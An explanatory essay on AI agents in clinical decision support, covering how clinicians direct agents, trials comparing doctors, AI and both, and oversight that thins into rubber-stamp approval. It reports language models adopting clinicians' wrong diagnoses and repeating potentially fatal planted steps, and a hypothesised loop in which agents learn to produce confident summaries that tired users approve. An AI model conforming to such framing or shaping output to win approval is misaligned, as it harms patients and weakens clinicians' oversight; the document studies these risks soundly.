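Suppose an 81-year-old man has just learned that he has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause a stroke. Anticoagulant drugs lower the risk of stroke but raise the risk of serious bleeding, and he fell twice last winter. His doctor first asks an AI agent to prepare the decision about an anticoagulant rather than summarise his whole record. She states the goal and his priorities: he fears a stroke more than a bleed, and he can't travel for the regular blood tests that warfarin requires. She adds context that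 the record lacks, including that his weight has fallen to 58 kg since it was last entered. She limits the agent to searching the record and drafting an order, which it may not send. She checks its progress when it reports its findings, and then she and the patient decide.

The recommended dose of apixaban, a common anticoagulant, is halved for someone over 80 who weighs 60 kg or less. An agent that relied on the old weight would draft a normal-looking order for the wrong dose.

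*Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, by Dinc and Ardic, divides an agent's work between the clinician's steps into planning, action, reflection and memory. In this case, the agent would plan by breaking the goal into an ordered series of searches and calculations. It would act by retrieving the guidelines, estimating the bleeding risk and checking for drug interactions. Reflection means looking for missing or inconsistent data that the doctor should see, and memory carries findings from one step or visit to the next. Even a carefully directed agent therefore makes choices that the doctor did not, such as how far back to search for earlier bleeds.

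Clinicians at Duke University Health System direct an AI agent called Scout in this way for chart preparation. In eleven months, 2,635 people there used it for 80,465 tasks (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*). A clinician opens one patient's chart, types an instruction and chooses a time range. Scout searches notes, test results, medications and scans in several rounds, then returns an answer with a source link for every claim. It does not diagnose or recommend treatment. In a randomised trial across seven specialties, clinicians finished their tasks in 37.6% less time with Scout, and the answers were more complete and no less accurate.

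Setting limits on the model took expertise. Clinicians testing a task that wrote discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the mistake. The team rewrote the task to copy medication details word for word and to forbid dose calculations. They later built the same rule into Scout for every user.

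Users also direct Scout by reusing instructions. They ran 19% of its tasks from saved instructions, and in another 26.5% they repeated the same wording across patients. The saved instructions were more thorough than one-off requests (93% had several parts, compared with 32%), but their authors wrote them before meeting the patient. Duke therefore asks for more evidence as more people use an instruction. A clinician may use her own instruction freely if she checks each result, but one used by a group of six to twenty needs at least 30 evaluated runs.

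Some chart preparation runs without a clinician directing it. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) describes The Daily Dose, a tool triggered each morning by the clinic's schedule. It emails clinicians summaries of the day's patients and of clinical trials that might suit those patients. *The Daily Dose* (2026) reports that users said they saved very different amounts of time, and that some complained of inaccurate or irrelevant trial suggestions. Although the tool doesn't place orders, its email influences what clinicians think about first.

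The same ambiguity affects drafted orders. Microsoft's *Manage orders in DAX Copilot for Epic* describes software that records a consultation, picks out the clinician's spoken instructions and turns them into suggested orders. If the doctor has said "apixaban, 2.5 milligrams twice a day", the draft reflects a decision she has already made. Healthcare Dive reported that Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic records, has a tool that can suggest orders based on the conversation. If such a tool drafted an order for a brain scan because the patient had mentioned his falls, the doctor would first see the idea as a draft to accept or reject. The two drafts could look alike on her screen, although she would have directed only the first.

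### The director's framing shapes the answer

A natural way for clinicians to give an AI system context is to tell it what they already think. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the answer. They took 61 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and removed everything from the clinicians' discussion onwards. They tested eight language models at various reasoning settings and ran every case 20 times in each condition. Their headline results count each combination of model and setting as a separate "model", for a total of 21.

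The researchers first gave each model only the case. In the expert condition, they added sensible next steps and a clinician's list of possible diagnoses that included the correct one. In the misleading condition, they deleted the correct diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. They always instructed the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

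Expert context raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and all 21 models improved. Misleading context lowered it by 5.4 points on average, and the fall was statistically significant in 14 models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. The models also moved towards the clinician's list. They shared at least three diagnoses with the expert in 65.8% of runs without the list and 93.5% with it. For next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the lists that real clinicians had written in Everett and colleagues' earlier trial, the share of runs with at least three shared diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

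The 20.4-point gain overstates the benefit of direction. The expert's list contained the answer, so a model could improve its score by copying, and Lopez and colleagues could not separate copying from better reasoning. A doctor whose list already includes the right diagnosis doesn't need the AI to add it, although she may benefit from seeing it ranked higher, which expert context also achieved. A second opinion is most valuable when her list lacks the answer, and in those cases showing the list to the AI made it less likely to help. GPT-5 without extra reasoning named the missing diagnosis in 65.1% of runs after seeing the deficient list, compared with 75.5% when it saw only the case. The AI was still a useful check, but it would have been more useful if the doctor had withheld her list at first.

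The clinician may also want to know what it means when the AI changes its answer to agree with her. Lopez and colleagues asked each model to commit to a diagnosis, then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one if it was right. Dividing the rate at which models switched from wrong to correct answers by the rate at which they switched from correct to wrong ones shows how well a change of answer separates good arguments from bad.

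| Model | Switched to the correct diagnosis | Switched to a wrong diagnosis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 1.03 |
| GPT-5, no extra reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, more reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 11.9% | 6.6% | 1.8 |

An AI system's independence makes it more useful to consult but also harder to direct. Suppose a doctor disagrees with the model, knows that one of them is right, and thinks either equally likely. If GPT-4o then switches to her diagnosis, her confidence in it should rise only from 50% to about 51%. If GPT-5 with more reasoning switches, she can be about 81% confident. But when the clinician was right, that version also kept its wrong answer almost three-quarters of the time.

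Models can repeat a clinician's bad advice as well as her mistaken diagnosis. Of the planted next steps that clinicians had rated potentially fatal, the models repeated an average of 32.1% in at least one of 20 runs, but only 5.3% in more than half the runs. Keeping only the steps that appear in more than half the runs would therefore remove most of this advice while retaining about 73% of the helpful steps. Gemini 3 Pro would probably have suggested many of the harmful steps even without the clinician's advice, because seeing the planted steps barely changed how much its own list overlapped with them.

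A clinician can reduce the damage by admitting doubt. Adding a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" recovered most or all of the lost diagnoses in the three models tested, without losing the gains from expert context. But it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians get the AI's list before sharing their own. Clinical trials have also examined which should come first.

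Companies have since replaced most of these models, but the problem remains. In *ROUNDS* (November 2026), Fang, Chen and colleagues gave seven mostly small models 1,035 cases, then a wrong diagnosis for each, attributing the same diagnosis to either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours. Every model was less accurate after the clinicians' version than after the neighbours', by 4.6 to 38.2 points, partly because the two versions were worded differently. When the researchers changed only the description of the source, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was still lower with clinicians (64.9%) than with neighbours (71.8%), so a doctor's authority alone can make a model more likely to accept her mistake.

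Newer models may resist copying a person's mistake and still give unstable diagnoses. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), when a patient's mistaken belief was close to the correct diagnosis, GPT-5.6 Luna adopted it in only 15.7% of conversations but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%. All these experiments tested models on the right question, the diagnosis, so they can't show how often a model would object if a doctor asked only for a second blood pressure drug when the patient needed to stop taking ibuprofen.

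### When direction thins into approval

A doctor can frame a task well and still lose control of it. One clinical researcher interviewed for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari et al., 2026) gave the example of ordering a wheelchair, which involves nurses, doctors, administrators and many forms. An agent that managed the whole process would save a great deal of time because the doctor would not have to specify each step. But after giving a one-sentence instruction, the doctor would mostly just answer the agent's requests for permission.

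Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain why those requests give her less control than they seem to. Their position paper, published in August, is about agents in general. An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while also authorising the agent's actions, following its plan and foreseeing the consequences. The agent produces plans, searches and drafts faster than she can read them. She starts approving whatever it shows her so that it can continue, and she stops looking closely. By then the agent determines when to consult her and what she sees, so she has become a reviewer of a task she started.

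A long chain also hides errors. If an agent takes 20 steps and has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, only about 82% of its chains will contain no error. Some errors will be harmless, and the agent may correct others. But a doctor who reads only the final order for apixaban can't tell that the dose is based on the patient's weight from last year unless the agent displays the weight or she thinks to check it.

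Mitchell and colleagues also hypothesise a feedback loop. If developers count approvals as successes and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that tired users readily accept. Much of the paper's direct evidence about agents comes from programmers rather than clinicians. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, and because agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses.

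The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose try to reserve the clinician's attention for the decisions that need it. An agent might batch related actions and stop for explicit verification only before a consequential one. The clinician might record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. A hospital could also plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether anyone catches them, though Mitchell and colleagues concede that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

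Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, researchers and clinicians in the United States between August and December 2025. Companies were advertising autonomous agents, but interviewees described tools that worked under almost total human oversight, and one called current systems "0% autonomous". Narrow exceptions now exist, such as the automated prescription renewals in Utah. Those exceptions aside, this finding is compatible with the preceding account, though the two seem opposed, because a person can be involved at every step and still direct very little. One interviewee thought the clinician's role was evolving into "chaperoning" and suspected that verifying AI output was a bigger bottleneck than generating it.

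The sample was small and included few people who mainly treat patients, so the interviews can't show how common chaperoning is. A more encouraging example from the interviews is an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, which cut a clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five. The clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. She is directing the assistant in those five minutes only if she tells it what to aim for, such as less tremor at the cost of slightly slurred speech, rather than just inspecting the settings it has chosen.

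### g-AMIE: the physician at the end of the chain

Google's researchers have built and tested a system in which nearly all of this chain happens before the physician first looks at the case. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, an adaptation of Google's conversational system for diagnosis, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). g-AMIE interviews patients but may not give them individual medical advice. A physician supervises it asynchronously, so she doesn't have to be present during the interview.

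g-AMIE interviews the patient by text, beginning with a broad history. Once it has a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions intended to distinguish between them. It then summarises the patient's answers, invites corrections and tells the patient that a physician will receive the transcript. During the interview, a second agent checks each message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that offers a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient. A third agent writes a clinical note, including a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The physician later opens the note and draft beside the transcript, edits whatever she wishes, and either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

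Vedadi and colleagues tested the system on 60 invented cases played by actors. For comparison, 20 early-career primary care physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed patients under the same ban on giving advice. Twenty physicians with more experience supervised all the cases without knowing whether a person or the AI had taken the history, and 19 others rated the results.

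| Outcome | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews free of individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Favourable rating for overall quality after oversight | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

Supervising g-AMIE took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the clinicians, who had no training in the unusual task of interviewing by text while withholding advice. Actors with prepared answers are also easier to interview than patients.

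The supervising physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's list of diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. They did correct invented details, and their changes tended to improve the follow-up plans. Some of the apparent harm may reflect disagreement about what a note is for, since the physicians often cut g-AMIE's long explanations, which the raters may have wanted. The result still fits the break-even condition for review, because most of g-AMIE's proposals were already good.

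Vedadi and colleagues call the system physician-centred, and ten outpatient physicians helped to design its review screen. But the supervising physician arrives after g-AMIE has chosen the questions, ended the interview and framed the problem. The ban on advice limits g-AMIE, but the developers set it for every patient. In an individual case, the physician reviews work g-AMIE has already done, and can take direction only by withholding the message and starting again in her own consultation. When interviewed, supervisors wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient. If they could send g-AMIE back with a question, such as what the patient takes for knee pain, they would regain part of the director's role.

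A later study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), kept the clinician's own consultation with the patient. AMIE interviewed 100 real patients in Boston up to five days before an urgent care visit, while a physician watched each conversation live, and no supervisor had to stop one. The treating clinicians received the transcript and a summary, but in 16 of 60 completed surveys they reported having no chance to review either before the appointment. They could still question the patient themselves, whereas under g-AMIE's arrangement a physician who didn't read the transcript could contribute only her authorisation.

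### Teammates, and directors who know less

Advocates of AI "teammates" want clinicians involved throughout the AI's work rather than only at the end. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary in a radiology journal, argues for giving AI the work of recall, synthesis and paperwork, while clinicians contribute context, ethical judgement and accountability. Its examples include a system that assembles records for a tumour board, the meeting at which specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. The system cut preparation from hours to minutes and left the discussion to the specialists. The commentary accepts autonomy for some high-volume, low-risk tasks, such as reporting normal chest X-rays.

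Some of the commentary's evidence doesn't support its conclusion. It emphasizes a Stanford experiment in which a team of the best individual AI agents reached 67.7% diagnostic accuracy, while a team of weaker agents that worked together better reached 77.4%. This shows that how agents work together matters, but both teams were entirely AI, so it doesn't show that a human teammate would have helped. The commentary also cites a study in which strong clinicians became much less accurate when they used AI. That is at least as much a reason for caution about clinicians working with AI as about AI working alone.

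In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026), Basile Njei, a physician at Yale, calls the human an "orchestrator" who has to be in charge, not merely in the loop, and who treats an agent's work like that of any other member of the team. In the article's example of what a clinician can add, a sepsis algorithm that has no information about a patient's kidney failure may recommend intravenous fluids that would kill him.

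A clinician who knows less than the system may direct it badly. The misleading context in Lopez and colleagues' study is a small-scale example, as are the 13 lists of diagnoses that experienced physicians made worse. Njei himself thinks clinicians should be open to AI findings that hold up repeatedly even if nobody can yet explain them. That is reasonable, but it weakens the clinician's position as orchestrator, because if she can't follow the reasoning, she has to rely on the system's track record. A hospital can assess that record better from thousands of cases than she can from one.

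But a clinician who knows less about medicine than the system can still know more about the patient. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, blinded physicians found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in their lists of diagnoses or the safety of their plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had met the patients and knew the clinic, while AMIE had only a text conversation. The doctor treating the man with atrial fibrillation can use that kind of knowledge without steering the medical answer. She can tell the agent his weight, that he fears a stroke, and that it must not send the order, and wait until it has recommended a drug before mentioning the one she has in mind.

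## Clinicians, AI and the two together: what the trials show

A doctor's knowledge of her patient may help her and an AI system do better together than the AI would alone, but she may also make its advice worse. The best-known principle in medical informatics is the "fundamental theorem" that Charles Friedman, an American researcher, proposed in 2009. It holds that a person working with an information resource is better than the same person working without it, provided the resource offers something the person doesn't already know. It doesn't compare the two together with the resource alone. Friedman did not prove the theorem, and it is better understood as a standard that medical software ought to meet.

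The theorem does not cover the computer working alone. This made sense when hardly anyone planned to let a computer treat patients by itself, but a trial can now confirm the theorem and also show that the computer would have done better without the person.

A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI assistant for its doctors needs to know whether doctors do better with it than without it. To decide whether to let the assistant act without doctors, the hospital needs to know whether AI alone does better than doctors with AI. Many of the most striking results compare AI alone with doctors alone, which isn't enough for either decision because doctors with AI might outperform both.

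### Two results from 2024

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested the theorem with a modern language model. In late 2023, the study randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases either with their usual resources, such as Google and the reference site UpToDate, or with those resources plus GPT-4. The six cases described real patients and were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. Each physician had an hour. Graders who didn't know which physicians had used GPT-4 scored each physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

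Physicians scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). On the same cases without a physician, GPT-4 scored a median of 92%, an adjusted difference of 16 points (2 to 30) from the physicians without AI.

The interval is wide because the researchers tested GPT-4 alone on only six cases, three times each. They had also refined its instructions beforehand, whereas only 8 of the 50 physicians used a language model every week. The scoring may have helped GPT-4 too, since a language model readily writes out the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and a hurried doctor may not.

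In the same year, Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises its results, which are given in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, as Friedman's theorem would predict, but 0.23 lower than whichever partner was better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average score for a person with AI would be at about the 74th percentile of scores for people alone, but only about the 41st percentile of scores for the better partner alone.

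The average of −0.23 combines two opposite results. The combination beat people by 0.46 where they were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI was better. One would expect this from the break-even condition for review. Margondai and colleagues also cite a radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues that suggests a mechanism. In that experiment, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading.

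The meta-analysis is a weak guide to medicine today. It covered many kinds of task outside medicine, and most of the experiments used simple classifiers that predate current language models. Chance within the experiments explains only about 2% of the variation in their results, so the average may describe few of them well. Tasks were also not assigned at random to a strong or a weak AI, so the tasks on which AI was stronger may have differed in other ways.

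### Trials that compare all three

Several of the researchers behind the 2024 trial suspected that the physicians had lacked a good way of working with GPT-4. Everett and colleagues therefore used the same six cases and scoring but changed how the physicians and GPT-4 worked together. The physician and a customised GPT-4 each analysed the case. GPT-4 then set out where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and criticised each proposed diagnosis. Of the 70 physicians who took part, those who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own averaged 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%.

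The cases were the same as in 2023, and GPT-4 alone and physicians alone each scored about as well as before. The better team scores therefore suggest that how physicians and AI work together matters a great deal. But the physicians also differed, with about 39% using generative AI every week, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. The 75% baseline also comes from the same doctors' first attempt at each case rather than from a separate control group, and a second attempt might have raised their scores a little even without AI.

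The difference between the teams and GPT-4 alone was not statistically significant. This doesn't establish that they were equal, because the researchers scored only 30 answers from GPT-4 alone and had planned the trial to detect differences of about ten points. The teams didn't do better, though. AI's clearest benefit was preventing very poor answers. Consulting GPT-4 after answering without it raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

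Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9 points better on those decisions than doctors who saw it second. One possible reason is that GPT-4 conformed to the doctor's diagnoses when the doctor went first. In a sample of cases, Lopez and colleagues found that GPT-4's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, but only 3% when GPT-4 had gone first.

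*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists two more studies with all three comparisons. In 2025 Goh and colleagues published a trial of treatment decisions, with 92 physicians and five written cases. McDuff and colleagues asked 20 internists for possible diagnoses in 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The table includes these two studies, the two trials above, and Chanda and colleagues' study of CORA, the system that answers dermatology questions. The last column shows the share of the gap between clinicians alone and AI alone that the combination closed.

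| Study | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Goh and colleagues, treatment decisions | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| McDuff and colleagues | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
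| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 71% |

AI alone scored highest in every row, although some of the differences are too small to rely on and three of the rows use the same six cases. The last column varies far more than the ranking. In one trial, doctors gained almost nothing from the AI, and in another they nearly caught up with it. A hospital that saw only the first row might remove its doctors from the process when it needed to give them a better screen.

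In all of these studies, the doctor and the AI also read the same text, so the doctor had few chances to add information that the AI lacked.

Doctors may have something to add even when they work only from written cases. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) built a test from 100 questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, with details altered to protect the patients. In a randomised study in April 2026, 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases. They used ordinary resources without AI for two, a chat window to GPT-5.4 for two, and any tool they liked for the other two. Since every physician worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between physicians largely cancelled out.

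A plan scored well if it included the appropriate actions and left out inappropriate ones, and the most harmful errors counted most. Physicians scored higher with access to AI than without it, but lower than leading models alone. Those who used GPT-5.4 exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case and left many of its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added every suggestion they received, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' original plans and GPT-5.4's advice, which suggests that the physicians and GPT-5.4 had missed different things.

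That calculation is the best evidence in these trials that a team could beat AI alone, but it is hypothetical because nobody wrote the combined plans. It also used GPT-5.4's results as the physicians had used it, and careful instructions might have produced much better ones. However, the scoring may favour AI. Eight language models generated the possible actions that specialists then rated, so a doctor's sound idea could score nothing if no model had generated it. The automated grader also tended to count a step as missing if a plan only implied it, which could penalise doctors who write briefly.

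Wu and colleagues also tested having AI systems review other AI systems' plans. This didn't always help, but plans improved when a strong model made the final revision, and models from different companies corrected one another better than a model corrected itself. A hospital considering whether to remove its clinicians would therefore have to compare them with a second AI as well as with no reviewer. It would still need some safeguard, because following the AI's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, mostly through omissions. The figure for doing nothing was 37%.

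### AI alone against clinicians alone

Three prominent papers from 2026 report larger advantages for AI, but none of them tested clinicians and AI together. The first, by Brodeur and colleagues in *Science*, describes six experiments with OpenAI's o1 and is separate from the study in which AMIE interviewed patients in Boston. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, o1 scored 89% on treatment decisions and physicians scored 34%. On diagnostic reasoning, o1 scored 97% and physicians scored 74%.

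The most realistic experiment used 76 real cases from an emergency department. Working from what was known at triage, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 51 cases (67.1%), compared with 42 (55.3%) for the physician. Both gave a second opinion from text alone, without scans.

The other two papers appeared in *Nature* in June. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested a new version of Google's AMIE on illnesses that change over time. One part of the system talks to the patient while another reads clinical guidelines and writes the plan. In each of 100 scenarios, an actor playing the patient had three text consultations with AMIE and three with one of 21 primary care physicians.

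Specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate after 95% of first visits, compared with 72% for the physicians. By the third visit, the figures were 98% and 81%. The gap was wider for treatment advice, which they judged precise enough after 96% of AMIE's first visits and 62% of the physicians'. A precise plan names the drug, dose and duration. In a clinic, ordering software often fills in the dose and a pharmacist may check it, but the physicians in the study typed their plans as free text without either kind of help. They also worked from British guidelines, although they practised in Canada and India.

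The scenarios covered weeks or months, but the visits were only a day or two apart, which made the physicians' task easier because they had less time to forget earlier visits. Liévin and colleagues conclude that AMIE is not ready for use with real patients.

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent, MIRA, that could take a wider range of actions. In a simulated hospital record system, MIRA questioned patients, ordered tests, prescribed drugs, booked operations and arranged admissions. The cases came from the records of real emergency patients in Boston, but another language model played the patient. MIRA was right in 87.8% of 311 cases covering eight diagnoses, including appendicitis and pneumonia. On the same cases, four board-certified physicians were right in 78.1% and a group of six doctors with mixed experience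 in 71.1%.

MIRA's simulated patients gave histories based on hospital discharge summaries, which doctors write once they know how the case turned out. These histories are likely to be tidier than what a frightened patient says in an emergency department. All the patients in this comparison also had one of the eight conditions and had been admitted. Ferber and colleagues tested the decision to admit separately, using 80 constructed cases of pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. MIRA admitted every patient who needed it, but also 9 of the 42 who could have gone home.

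The simulation probably made the physicians look less thorough than they are. They requested 28% of the blood measurements that the real hospital had taken, while MIRA requested 51%. Doctors normally order these in ready-made panels, but Ferber and colleagues removed the panels to make MIRA's task harder and tested the physicians under the same conditions. The physicians also requested a physical examination in only 88% of cases, but they had to remember to select it without a patient in front of them.

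Other studies have restricted clinicians further. Margondai and colleagues describe one in which a Microsoft system diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 generalist physicians averaged 20%. The researchers had barred the physicians from using search engines or consulting colleagues.

| Study | Compared | Source of the cases | What clinicians lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues; Everett and colleagues | Clinicians, AI and both together | Written summaries of real patients | Any contact with the patient |
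| Wu and colleagues | Clinicians, AI and both together | Altered versions of real requests for specialist advice | The patient and the full record |
| Brodeur and colleagues, emergency cases | Clinicians and AI | Real emergency records | The patient and the scans |
| Liévin and colleagues | Clinicians and AI | Actors | Sight and sound of the patient, examination, ordering software, a pharmacist |
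| Ferber and colleagues | Clinicians and AI | Real records, with a simulated patient | A real patient, panels of blood tests |

These restrictions bias the results in different ways. An AI system that replaced a doctor could not press on a painful abdomen, so a text comparison is a reasonable test of the AI but a poor test of the doctor, who could have examined the patient. The cardiologist Eric Topol has this kind of gap in mind when he treats the AMIE and MIRA results as preliminary and says, in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, that they do not reflect real-world medicine.

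The age of the AI systems biases the results in the other direction. AMIE ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and MIRA on GPT-4o and o1-preview, all several generations old. Current models would probably do better on the same cases. But using a better model wouldn't fix the use of actors in place of patients, and neither the AI's nor the clinicians' decisions affected anyone's treatment in any of these comparisons.

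### A trial with patients in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial in which the decisions did affect treatment. It took place in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that belong to Penda Health, a private network. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a senior colleague to consult. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that ran on GPT-4o. The tool read what the officer entered in the patient's record, offered advice unprompted, and showed a red alert if an entry seemed wrong or harmful. The officer could accept, change or ignore the advice.

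Penda had reason to expect a benefit from AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, a 2025 study of the tool in the same network, describes it as a safety net against errors. Agweyu and colleagues report that this earlier study covered about 40,000 visits and found better documentation and fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment.

In the trial, treatment failed within 14 days in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officer had AI Consult, and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups, with one supplying 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the other. The results are compatible with anything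 from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The records improved much more clearly. Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI, while the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents that GPT-4o cost to run. However, officers with AI were no more likely to prescribe antibiotics correctly for fever or to start treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure.

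*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* uses the Kenyan trial to answer an essay in *JAMA* that predicts AI alone will soon give the best care. Ranji, a physician in San Francisco and a co-author of the NOHARM study, relies on Avedis Donabedian's 1960s distinction between the structure of care, its processes and its outcomes. A process is something a clinician does, such as choosing a test or following a guideline, and an outcome is what happens to the patient. Hospitals have spent decades improving processes that were easy to measure, and some of those improvements did patients little good. Most of the studies in which AI beats doctors measure processes, often with simulated patients.

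Ranji is right that a better plan on paper may not help the patient. But he slightly overstates the result when he writes that the AI "did not affect" treatment failure, because the trial could not rule out a modest benefit. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without AI, which left little room for improvement, and Penda already audited its clinicians' work. By Ranji's reasoning, neither a better plan from AI alone nor a doctor's corrections to a plan prove that the patient gets better care.

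The Kenyan trial tested clinical officers with AI against clinical officers without it, which is Friedman's comparison. No group of patients received care from AI alone, so the result can't show whether patients would have done better or worse without an officer.

Someone who favours autonomous care might still suspect that the officers wasted good advice. Experts reviewed the advice behind 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of it definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officer's response clinically justified only 28.4% of the time. On these figures, more patients would have received the care the experts preferred if the officers had followed the advice more often.

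This is far from evidence that the officers could be removed. AI Consult relied on what they had asked, seen and typed. Without them, the AI would have had to take the history itself, and someone would still have had to look into a child's ears or feel for a swollen spleen. The 1,000 alerts also came from cases in which the AI had flagged something, so they can't show how often it failed to flag an officer's mistake.

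### What would show that removing the clinician improves care

The direct test would be a trial in which some patients receive care from an AI system without clinician review, and others from clinicians who use the same system. A third group, treated by clinicians without AI, would show whether either arrangement was better than ordinary care. No study described here has done this with real patients.

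The clinicians with AI would need a good way of working with it. The difference between 76% in the first GPT-4 trial and 85% in the second shows how easily a poor arrangement could make removing the clinician look attractive. The researchers would also have to keep counting patients in the AI group after the AI passed them to a clinician. Otherwise, handing over difficult patients could improve the AI's results. If nurses collected information for the AI, its cost would include their time.

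Ranji wants such comparisons to measure health outcomes, patients' experience, safety and unintended consequences. When outcomes are rare or slow to appear, researchers can at least judge care by more than the written record. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues did this at two clinics in Nigeria (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026). Health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after reading an AI's comments. Physicians at the clinic then assessed both versions without knowing which was which, and the researchers also used laboratory tests. The same method could compare a clinician's final plan with one the AI wrote alone.

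Differences in rare harms would be the hardest to detect. In the Kenyan trial, 33 of nearly 9,700 patients died or went into hospital, about 0.34%. A trial would need roughly 64,000 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of a quarter in that rate, before allowing for similarities between patients of the same clinician. Agweyu and colleagues likewise report simulations suggesting that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

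A trial might instead find that AI alone was no worse than clinicians with AI, within a margin the researchers had set in advance. Removing the clinician might then free her to treat others who need her more, although the trial would not show that her removal improved care for the original patients. Where patients would otherwise see nobody, AI alone should be compared with no care, and it could be worth using even if a clinician with AI would do better.

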